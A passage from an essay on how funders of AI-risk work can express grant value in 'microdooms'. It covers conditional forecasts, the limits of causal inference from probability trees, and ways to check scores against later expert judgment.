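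Suppose an evaluator with a 10% baseline names an event with a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and would put the risk at 26% if it happens and 6% if it doesn't. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 26% + 0.8 × 6% = 10%. Since the pathway estimate for the running example is proportional to the baseline, the evaluator can commit to revising 11 microdooms to 28.6 if the event happens and 6.6 if it doesn't. A reader in 2030 could check whether the evaluator made the revision.

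The institute's result shows that interviews can find better questions, though eight forecasters is a small group. It doesn't show that anyone's probability of extinction is right. The measure of a question's informativeness depends on the forecasters' own predictions of how they would change their minds. Those changes may also be small. In the institute's 2023 project with sceptics and worried participants, one of the best questions was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

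An evaluator also cannot determine a grant's effect from a tree. In the earlier example, companies will be either careful, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a 50% chance of using a safety tool, or reckless, with an 18% risk and a 5% chance of using it. The two cases are equally likely. The probability of catastrophe is 3.5% if companies use the tool and 12.5% if they don't. The difference is 90,000 microdooms, but the tool does not cause any of it. The risk is lower when companies use the tool only because those companies are more likely to be careful.

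A bookkeeping score is easier to test, because it only has to rank grants well. A funder could score 100 grants in microdooms and record a quick gut rating for each. Five years later, specialists who had seen neither list would judge which grants had mattered most. If the microdoom scores predicted those judgments no better than the gut ratings did, the extra work would be hard to justify. If the microdoom scores predicted them better, the funder would have evidence that the ranking was useful, but not that the scores measured the actual amount of risk reduced. The specialists could share the evaluator's mistakes about how AI might cause a catastrophe, however, and both would then favour the same wrong grants.
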